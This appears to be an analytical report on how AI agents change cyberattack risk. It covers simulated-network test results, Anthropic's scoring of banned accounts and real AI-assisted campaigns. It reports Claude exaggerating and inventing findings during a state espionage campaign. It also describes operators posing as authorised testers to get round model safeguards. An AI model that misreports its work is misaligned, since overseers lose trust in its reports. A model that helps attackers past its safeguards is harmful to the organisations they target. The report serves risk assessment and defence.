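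Its researchers identify the main bottleneck as developing an "elite exploit". Such an attack on widely used software spreads without any action by the user and gives the attacker a high level of remote control. The three parts of their calculation are how many attackers are capable of this, how willing they are to release a worm, and how much damage would result. They treat willingness as a separate term, whereas Murray and colleagues include it in the number of attackers and attempts.

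The researchers used data on past worms and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to estimate what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. They concluded that the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. Under this scenario, the survey's median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median for total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

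The survey figures imply a larger increase than the main conclusion does. If damage rises two- to fivefold, AI accounts for between half and four-fifths of the new total, and half of $20 billion is already $10 billion. The researchers were probably right to be more cautious than their respondents, given the small sample and patchy evidence.

Even the survey's increase in expected damage is modest compared with the change in capability. A quarter of moderately skilled attackers would be able to get past what had been the main bottleneck, but expected damage would rise at most about fivefold. One likely reason is that some states can already build such worms, so some damage was expected even without AI help. Another is that attackers who could build one may not want to, because a worm that destroys data earns its maker little and is hard to keep away from targets the attacker would rather spare.

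All of these figures are conditional on AI providing the ability, and they don't measure how likely that is. A model that can write working exploits may still not provide it, because many exploits need the victim to do something or give only limited control. The researchers recommend that AI companies test specifically for elite exploits. The people they surveyed did not agree on which safeguards or release policies would help most.

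### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Evidence on how steps combine now comes from tests as well as expert estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or AI agents can practise attacks. An agent completes a range only if it succeeds at every step, so the result measures the whole chain.

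AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the range has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

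AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker, as they had in The Last Ones, so an agent had to find unintended weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

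| Range | AI model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 (reports differ) |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

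EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its tries, so it almost certainly succeeds most of the time under these conditions. It may not always succeed, since even with a true success rate of 78% it would have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in twelve tries.

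The attack was also fast and cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues assumed that a completed attack on a much easier target takes about ten days of work. At $30,000 a year, the salary they mention for a Russian specialist, that work would cost about $1,200. An amateur at the OC1 level, with up to $1,000 to spend, could afford up to 20 runs at $50 each.

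These costs weaken the lowest estimate of yearly ransomware attempts, 150, which was based on how much work ten people can do. If agents do most of that work, the remaining limits are infrastructure, the risk of arrest and the time it takes to negotiate with victims. The simulated experts who doubted that attempts would rise much were assessing much weaker AI.

### What the simulated networks leave out

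Nobody was defending Zero Energy. A similar real company might have staff or a contractor watching for intruders, who could cut off a suspicious account. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions that could raise an alarm, and each has a 2% chance of leading a defender to end the attack. An agent that would otherwise always succeed would then succeed only 13% of the time. At $50 a run, each success would still cost less than $400, but the attacker would leave evidence at many companies. Speed helps the attacker, because a security team that takes a day to respond is too late to stop a five-hour attack.

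A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The ranges also cover only part of an attack. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies "where access to a network has been gained". That assumes the attacker has already completed the first ransomware step, which succeeds 60% of the time in the baseline. Completing a range also doesn't involve choosing a profitable victim or collecting a ransom. If 30% of victims pay, an agent that never fails at the technical steps still earns nothing from the other 70%. Agents have carried out much of a real espionage campaign, so they can get results outside a simulation, but their success rates in the ranges don't apply to real companies.

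### How well the results fit the multiplication

Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones is equally hard and an agent stops at its first failure. To finish 3 runs in 10, it needs a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and to finish 6 in 10, it needs 98.4%. Under these simplified assumptions, the later version of Mythos Preview doubled its success rate by improving about two percentage points per step.

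The number of steps that agents completed is a rough check on whether the steps were equally hard. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model in April, averaged 16 steps. An agent with that average and the same chance of success at each step would finish about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three of those runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If the steps had been equally hard, the failed runs would have averaged about 12.

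Both AI models therefore got further before failing than the simple model predicts, most likely because the early steps were easier and the agents got stuck at a harder one later. With so few runs, the evidence is weak, but it suggests a bottleneck more than a steady risk of failure at every step.

Multiplying scores on separate tasks would give a badly wrong estimate of an agent's chance of completing a whole attack. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. If all 32 steps of the range The Last Ones were as hard as those puzzles, it would complete the range about twice in 100,000 tries. It did so two or three times in ten. Most steps in a real attack are easier than an expert puzzle, and an agent can often retry a step that fails. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking experts what a score implies for each step, but that leaves the most important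 part of the calculation to judgement.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is larger than any of their scenarios would suggest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on other tests. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on a test that requires a complete attack, from planning to recovery from mistakes. On separate challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% for the easy ones, 15% to 30% for the medium ones and 17% to 39% for the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest group. Success on the complete attacks roughly doubled, as it did on the medium and hard challenges, whereas one might expect a larger ratio for complete attacks if gains always multiplied along a chain. The separate challenges were not steps of the complete attacks, though, so the comparison only hints that gains don't always multiply.

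On Zero Energy, the same two models went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Compounding over many steps could explain this. In a chain of 30 steps, a 90% chance of success at each gives a 4% chance overall, while 99.9% gives 97%. A single bottleneck could explain it equally well, if the older model could never find a usable flaw and the newer ones always could. The newer models may also have found several routes, in which case a calculation based on one route would understate their chances.

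We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the final success rates, but we could from records of where GPT-5.6 Sol failed. If it always stopped at the same step, defenders should concentrate on that step. If it failed at a different step each time, the newer models have improved at every step, and fixing one weakness will not stop them for long.

So far, the measurements support the main idea behind the nine scenarios, that moderate progress on separate steps can suddenly increase the number of completed attacks. They don't support assuming that the steps are equally hard or that the rise will continue. Once a model completes every run on a network, improving at single steps can't raise its success rate there. Any further gains must come from harder or defended networks, or from more frequent attacks.

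### The NCSC's response

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the results, the NCSC said that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install fixes within hours. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC wants organisations to act faster on existing advice.

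The ransomware figures show why old advice can become more valuable. Suppose a company exposes less to the internet and so halves the attacker's chance of getting in, from 60% to 30%. Without AI, this lowers the attack's overall chance of success from 10.9% to 5.5%, and if every company did it, there would be about 109 fewer victims each year. If AI makes the four later steps certain to succeed, the same measure lowers the overall chance from 60% to 30%, and there would be 600 fewer victims. The measure halves the number of victims in both cases, but it prevents more successful attacks in the second because the later defences would not have stopped any of the attackers it keeps out.

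## Which attackers gain most, from records of misuse

AISI's tests show what AI agents can do to a simulated network, but not who would use them against a real one. The best evidence on that comes from companies whose models or cloud services attackers have used. These companies can see what an attacker asked for or left behind, but they seldom know what the attacker could have done without AI. Their records are therefore better evidence of who uses AI, and for what, than of how much AI helps them.

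### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. They matched each user's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations across 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

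| Part | Points | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, intelligence about the user |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the harm, and how far the user's way of reaching it allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

The names of the score's parts come from the usual risk formula, but "vulnerability" here means what the model can contribute, not the chance that an attack does damage. No part of the score directly measures how well defended the victim is. Intent and skill both count towards the threat part, so a skilled user whose purpose is unclear could get the same threat score as an unskilled one who obviously means harm.

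Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, because multiplying would make the whole score zero whenever one part was zero. They describe two cases in which that would be a mistake. In one, an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had helped make it. In the other, someone who clearly means harm uses Claude to build working malware, and nobody has found a victim yet. The impact is zero so far, but Anthropic would most like to catch the user at this stage.

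Three invented accounts show how much the choice matters. The last column is the product of the parts, each expressed as a share of its maximum, scaled to 100.

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling on everything | 21 | 21 | 18 | 60 | 22 |
| Almost no intent or skill | 2 | 33 | 25 | 60 | 4 |
| No victim so far | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Adding intent and capability gives all three accounts the same score. If the two were multiplied, investigators would look into the first account and ignore the third. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which users to investigate. Some harmless users will score highly, as the friendly navy would, but investigating them takes little effort.

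The sum is much less useful for forecasting harm. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether the attack will succeed, and nothing suggests that an account scoring 80 is twice as dangerous as one scoring 40. A sum also cannot show compounding. If all three parts of the first account rose by a quarter, its sum would also rise by a quarter, from 60 to 75, but its product would nearly double, from 22 to 42. The study's scores rose over the year, but they can't show whether risk rose faster than capability.

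### What the high scorers had in common

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, but the kind of work changed slightly. Building attack tools became 12% less common and phishing 8.6%, while searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated copying of data 6.2%. Attackers do the last two only once they are inside the network, and Guru and colleagues report that more people of low and middling skill were using AI at that stage.

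Most AI use was still preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts used it to write malware and 84% to avoid detection, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers on a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as clearly associated with high scores. The gap is modest, and the scoring method may partly explain it, because accounts earn points for impact and someone moving through a real network has usually done some harm already.

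The user's technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the total, so as not to compare skill with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score. Squaring that correlation shows that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques was a similarly poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

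They also ranked the accounts again without the skill grade, and the top six stayed in the same order. This support is weaker than it seems, because skill is one of four factors in a part worth 35 points, so removing it was unlikely to change the ranking much.

### Problems with the sample and the scores

Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from those that Anthropic had investigated and banned, choosing ones with enough detail about what the users had done. Users who gave up early probably left too little to analyse, and those who hid well may never have been banned.

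Selection of this kind can make skill look less important than it is. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, and 200 of them are skilled. Half of the skilled users and a tenth of the unskilled users do serious harm. The company catches everyone who does serious harm. It also catches half of the remaining skilled users, because their requests look alarming, and a tenth of the remaining unskilled users.

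| | Skilled users | Unskilled users | Correlation of skill with serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm among all users | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 0.42 |
| Serious harm among those caught | 100 of 150 (67%) | 80 of 152 (53%) | 0.14 |

In this example, skilled users are five times as likely to do serious harm, but an analyst who saw only the banned accounts would find hardly any difference. Selection could also work the other way if the most skilled and dangerous users are the best at avoiding detection. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger.

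Claude graded each user's skill based on the prompts and tools they used. Random errors in those grades would also weaken the correlation. If the grades have a correlation of 0.7 with people's true skill, the true correlation between skill and the rest of the score would be about 0.4 instead of the measured 0.28. Anthropic's automated safety classifiers contributed to the impact scores, and if they make some of the same mistakes as Claude, the correlation would look stronger than it is.

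The increase from 33.5% to 56.1% has several possible causes besides more dangerous attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also released more capable models during the year, which could have raised the vulnerability part even for users who behaved as before. Many accounts may also have scored close to the boundary between low and medium risk. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would produce the whole increase.

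The study also covers only one company's users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. The firm concludes that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

### An espionage campaign with few human hours

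The espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which it calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

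The human operators chose the targets. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from mapping the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the important decisions, such as when to move from scouting to breaking in and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

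This is a gain in volume for a group that was already strong. If an operation that used to take 100 hours of staff time now takes 15, the same staff could run between six and seven times as many operations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that did not work. If checking its work takes another 10 hours per operation, the staff could run only four times as many.

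Anthropic presents the campaign as evidence that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. The operators relied mainly on open-source tools and wrote their own software mostly to connect those tools to Claude. But the campaign is poor evidence that skill no longer matters, because an account can reach 100 only with full marks for each part, and skill counts towards one of them. The operators used that skill to build the system around the model.

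GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have revealed the danger. Guru and colleagues think the difference lay in how the group linked the techniques, so that an agent could go from one stage of the attack to the next without waiting for a person. ATT&CK had no entry for this. The group's intent was not obvious from its requests either, because the operators posed as employees of security firms carrying out authorised tests.

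### More than 600 firewalls

A much less skilled attacker carried out a far wider campaign a few months later. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, by the security staff of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group looking for money.

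The attacker got in through the firewalls' control pages, which the victims had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, and did not use any flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the campaign, write software, suggest commands and produce reports. AWS could see this because the attacker had left the plans, the code and the victims' details unprotected on a public server. Much of the code looked machine-written, with comments that only repeated function names.

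In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of staff passwords and then looked for the backup systems. Criminals often look for backups before a ransomware attack, since a victim without them is more likely to pay. AWS does not report that any ransomware attack followed.

The campaign mostly failed against better-defended targets. The attacker's notes list systems that were already patched and routes that were closed. The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker could not work out what had gone wrong or write anything new, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

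| | GTG-1002 | FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | State-sponsored group | Individual or small group |
| Skill without AI | High | Low to medium |
| Choice of targets | About 30, selected by people | Any device left exposed |
| Known result | A handful of intrusions | More than 600 devices, some networks explored further |
| Main difficulty | Checking results the AI had made up | Adapting when a plan failed |

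AWS judges that an operation of this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That seems right for the amount of custom software, but it is less certain for the number of devices, because criminals had tools for scanning the internet and trying common passwords long before language models. AI may therefore have added far fewer than 600 devices to those the attacker could have reached anyway. There were also fewer victims than devices, since some organisations owned several.

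The campaign fits both the view that AI brings more of the same attacks and the view that bottlenecks limit the harm. With AI, the attacker could repeat the easy first step across dozens of countries with little effort, but lack of skill was still the bottleneck at the harder steps.

### Thousands of passwords in six hours

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on how attackers use AI, found a similar gain in speed in its 8 September edition. According to CyberInsider, the edition combines Google's investigations of break-ins, its tracking of known groups and activity detected on its platforms.

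SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal passwords and other login details from elsewhere. The attacker needed only a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The article reports that the agents collected thousands of login details in under six hours and fixed problems along the way without a human operator.

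SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* concludes from Google's findings that AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of larger and better-funded groups. However, an attacker with few resources may still be skilled. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as a group called TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated actor. If SecurityWeek is right, the attacker was not a beginner, since TeamPCP has been attacking widely used collections of open-source software since March 2026 and writes its own malware. AI saved the group staff and time, which is not what the FortiGate attacker gained.

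Google also found state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea using AI for target research, translation, malware and cryptocurrency theft. John Hultquist, the company's chief analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that we can assume AI has helped the operations of all threat actors. Even if he is right, his statement doesn't show who benefited most, and neither it nor the six-hour case includes a comparison with the same groups' earlier performance.

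### Judging attackers by their skill

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Analysts have long treated advanced methods as a sign of a government attack and crude ones as a sign of petty criminals.

One of its cases is a French-speaking activist who worked alone, using access to Claude stolen from paying customers. The activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and got into at least 14. The methods included exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. A few years ago, an investigator who saw a new flaw, custom tools and more than a dozen political victims would probably have suspected an intelligence agency.

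Suppose states are behind 10 of every 100 campaigns, and advanced custom tools appear in 80% of the state campaigns but only 5% of the others. Such tools would then appear in 8 state campaigns for every 4.5 others, so when an analyst finds them, the chance that a state is responsible is 64%. If AI raises the 5% to 40% and states behave as before, the tools would appear in 8 state campaigns for every 36 others, and the chance would fall to 18%.

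A lack of skill can also mislead analysts about an attacker's motive. AWS concluded that the FortiGate attacker was probably after money, partly because the operation was unsophisticated. The indiscriminate choice of victims is better evidence for this, because an unskilled spy could also rely on AI.

Anthropic argues that state groups now differ from criminals mainly in their intent. Investigators can infer intent from what an attacker goes after. In another of the company's cases, a group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage took mailboxes from makers of drone components and studied a stolen drone vision system for days, which an ordinary thief would have little reason to do. But investigators often get this kind of evidence only after the attacker has chosen a victim or taken something, so defenders who used early signs of skill to decide which intruders to take seriously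 lose time.

The amount of work an attacker gives to AI is not a reliable replacement for skill as a measure of how dangerous they are. Anthropic found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Guru and colleagues suggest looking instead at the software attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack. Such software distinguished GTG-1002 in 2025, but anyone can now download programs that do much of the same job, and several groups in Anthropic's later cases used them. By the edition of 16 November 2026, Google described a growing move from basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents. If most attackers end up using such systems, defenders will learn little about how dangerous an attacker is from the fact that they have one.

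An attacker's skill still matters to a threat model, but how much depends on the victim. A company with a weak password on an exposed firewall was in danger from the FortiGate attacker however little that person understood, and an analyst who ignored unskilled attackers would miss that risk. But the attacker could not improvise, so a company that had closed the easy routes was fairly safe, and an analyst who treated every AI user as an expert would overstate the risk to it.

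That safety may not last. Anthropic found no case of attackers using its Fable or Mythos models for cyber operations, so these records come from people working with less capable models. A better model might have supplied some of the improvisation that the FortiGate attacker lacked. A few months later, the activist used Claude to develop and debug the code that exploited the new WordPress flaw, which suggests that models had already begun to provide this kind of help.

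### Weak, middling and strong attackers

In the misuse cases Anthropic reported, small groups matched some state operations in number of victims and speed, but the cases don't show that these groups can get into the same well-defended places. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the company's conclusion as the removal of the skill advantage that state hackers once had, which is too strong a claim for this evidence. Anthropic also says that it picked its most notable cases, which are not typical misuse, so beginners who tried a chatbot and got nowhere would not be among them.

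The best sign that the weakest attackers gain from AI is the growing number of low-skilled people in the 832 accounts who used it inside victims' networks. But in the Cambridge study of criminal forums, beginners got little from AI coding tools. Both findings can be true if a small share of beginners succeed and the rest drop out, because Anthropic's investigators mostly see those who succeed, while the forums are full of those who don't.

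The evidence is strongest that attackers of middling skill gain the most, measured by number of victims. Anthropic describes several groups of criminals that it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. In about 34 hours, one group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These criminals already knew how to sell data and extort victims, unlike the forum members who complained that they couldn't make money from their software. AI supplies technical labour, so it helps most when that is the main thing an attacker lacks. This agrees with CSIS's expectation that attackers in the middle would gain the most.

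Some apparent beginners in these records also had intermediate skills. Anthropic's cases include a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations and used AI to look for software flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Two members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

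Anthropic expects AI to lower the cost of attacks while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, which would make less valuable victims worth attacking. This mostly applies to people who attack for money. State groups already had budgets for valuable targets, and they gain in other ways. The Russian-linked group had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then rewrite the malware until those products no longer detected it. Such groups used to have to rebuild their tools, slowly and at great expense, each time defenders learned to recognise one.

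A small proportional gain for a state group can add more damage than a large one for a criminal group. Suppose AI helps a criminal group go from 10 victims a year to 40, each losing $200,000, and a state group go from 5 to 8, each losing $10 million. The criminal group's victims quadruple, which adds $6 million in damage, while the state group's increase by only 60% but add $30 million. Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's strength and the estimated increase in risk. Records of misuse can't show which attackers gain most either, because the strongest groups can run their own models, where no AI company will see them.

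## Whether added capability brings more attackers, attacks and harm

A successful attack leaves a victim who may report it or call for help, whatever AI model the attacker used. Victim counts can therefore include victims of attackers whom AI companies never see. These counts rose sharply in autumn 2026, a few months after the release of free software that lets an AI agent carry out most of an intrusion. They are better evidence that harm increased than of why it did, and they are weak evidence of what attackers want.

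### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, a phrase that doesn't specify the size of the increase. According to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the attackers combined agent software written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

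Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the attacks reportedly involved AI.

On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's required term for AI. The warning includes no count of incidents. The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting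 U.S. government*).

The broadest figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the changes below are from October 2025 to October 2026.

| Firm | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold |
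| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Threefold |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | No change |

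The median rise is about two-thirds, excluding the two firms that counted calls and requests. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, Kobie (2026) summarises the survey as showing that breaches doubled, but a doubling is the top of the range that many of the firms gave.

### More attempts, more successes or more damage

In the loss formula, a rise in breaches could come from more attempts or from a better chance of success. Companies seldom hire investigators for an attack that failed, so the incident counts mostly measure successes. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts and 20 successes a year, successes could rise by two-thirds because attempts increased to about 1,670 or because the success rate increased from 2% to about 3.3%.

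| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Only attempts rise | 1,667 | 2% | 33 |
| Only the chance of success rises | 1,000 | 3.3% | 33 |
| Many more attempts, each less likely to work | 5,000 | 0.67% | 33 |

The last case is probably closest to what the NCSC describes, which is agents trying all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. But automated attacks make it hard to decide what counts as one attempt. According to a November FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attackers in a campaign that compromised customers of a cloud backup service tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' systems. An analyst could record that campaign as one attack or as more than 2,250.

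Some evidence suggests that the additional attacks did less damage on average. At Rapid7, low-level intrusions rose sharply while the number of severe incidents stayed level. If 10 out of 100 incidents used to be severe, 10 out of 141 would be severe now, or about 7%. At Sophos, by contrast, the number of incidents was flat but billable hours rose by 23%, which suggests that each incident took more work.

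Total damage is harder to measure. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. In Japan, leaks over about half a year covered a cumulative total of some 260 million people, more than twice the population, so many people must have been counted more than once. Neither number measures what the victims lost, because a leaked email address and a leaked medical file both count as one record.

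A single theft can also account for most of the money lost. On 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to 6,000 of the $1 million losses in the example. The Reuters article mentions the theft in its account of a month of breaches attributed to AI tools, but does not explain what part AI played. If AI played little part, counting the theft would greatly exaggerate the damage from AI-assisted attacks.

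Ransom payments and fraud losses would better measure what criminals gained, but annual totals usually come out months after the year ends. These totals may also rise less than the number of break-ins. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, says that when one American firm agreed to pay a ransomware gang, the gang said it was too busy and asked the firm to wait. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells help to victims, but it fits the argument that other things limit attackers even when hacking gets faster, in this case the time it takes to negotiate and collect payment.

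The FBI's November alert also reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. This is faster than most organisations can respond. The three-hour figure doesn't measure how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it is announced.

### Other explanations for the rise

Recorded attacks may be rising because investigators are noticing more of them. The NCSC considers agent software easy to detect because it makes many rapid requests. Suppose 100 intrusions happen each month and victims notice 30 of them. If attackers switch to easier-to-detect tools and victims notice 50, the recorded number rises by two-thirds even though the number of intrusions stays the same. Publicity can have the same effect by leading companies to look for intruders they had missed.

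Relabelling is a weaker explanation. After the FBI published signs of AI-assisted attacks, investigators could recognise AI in cases they would previously have called ordinary. That could inflate the NCSC's figures for AI-assisted attacks, but it can't explain the rise in Japan's reports or the security firms' incident counts, because these also include attacks carried out without AI.

When investigators are overloaded, requests for help can rise faster than the number of victims. Suppose 100 victims normally call one firm each, but then there are 130 victims and each has to call an average of 2.3 firms to find one with time. The firms receive about 300 requests, triple the usual number, although the number of victims rose by only 30%. Segal said that Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Incident counts can understate the increase, because a firm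 that is full can't count the cases it refuses.

A few large campaigns could also produce many reports. If one attack on a supplier exposes 500 customers and each files a report, 500 breaches appear in the statistics. Japan's eightfold rise may partly reflect this, though News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the rise to AI removing the language barrier that had made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. If AI had that effect, the same tools would matter less in English-speaking countries, where there was no such barrier.

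Some of the increase also came before the autumn. Rapid7 describes "a year-long climb in volume", and steady growth of 2.9% a month would produce its 41% rise over twelve months. The free attack software that the FBI's warnings focus on came out only in July, so it can't explain growth in the first half of the year.

None of these explanations seems sufficient by itself. Most of the firms saw increases, even though they serve different customers in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. A regulator, which has no product to sell, also saw an increase. Successful attacks therefore probably rose in October, but the true increase could be well below two-thirds, and how much of it is due to AI is unknown.

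The timing is also uncertain because records lag behind events. On 22 September, Martin wrote that no rise in attacks had yet matched the record rate of software fixes. Two months later, the NCSC dated the marked rise to September. An analyst who concluded in September that AI was having little effect would have relied on incomplete data.

The autumn attacks don't show what criminals would do with the strongest AI models either. Many attackers used older open models with weak safeguards, according to Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike. AISI measured the jump in performance on its simulated networks using much stronger models, so comparing that jump with a two-thirds rise in breaches wouldn't show how much harm a given gain in capability causes.

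### How much defenders have offset

The breach counts already reflect whatever defenders achieved, with or without AI. To work out how much defenders' AI helped, an analyst would need to know how many breaches there would have been without it, which nobody has measured. If breaches would have doubled, for example, an actual rise of two-thirds means that defenders' AI cancelled a third of the increase, and if they would have tripled, it cancelled two-thirds.

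AI has helped defenders find flaws before attackers exploit them. In October, researchers used it to find long-hidden vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and European governments took sites offline as a precaution. Taking a website offline for a day is much less harmful than losing the data behind it, but it still disrupts service. CyberScoop reports that outages in the United States in November also appeared to come partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found.

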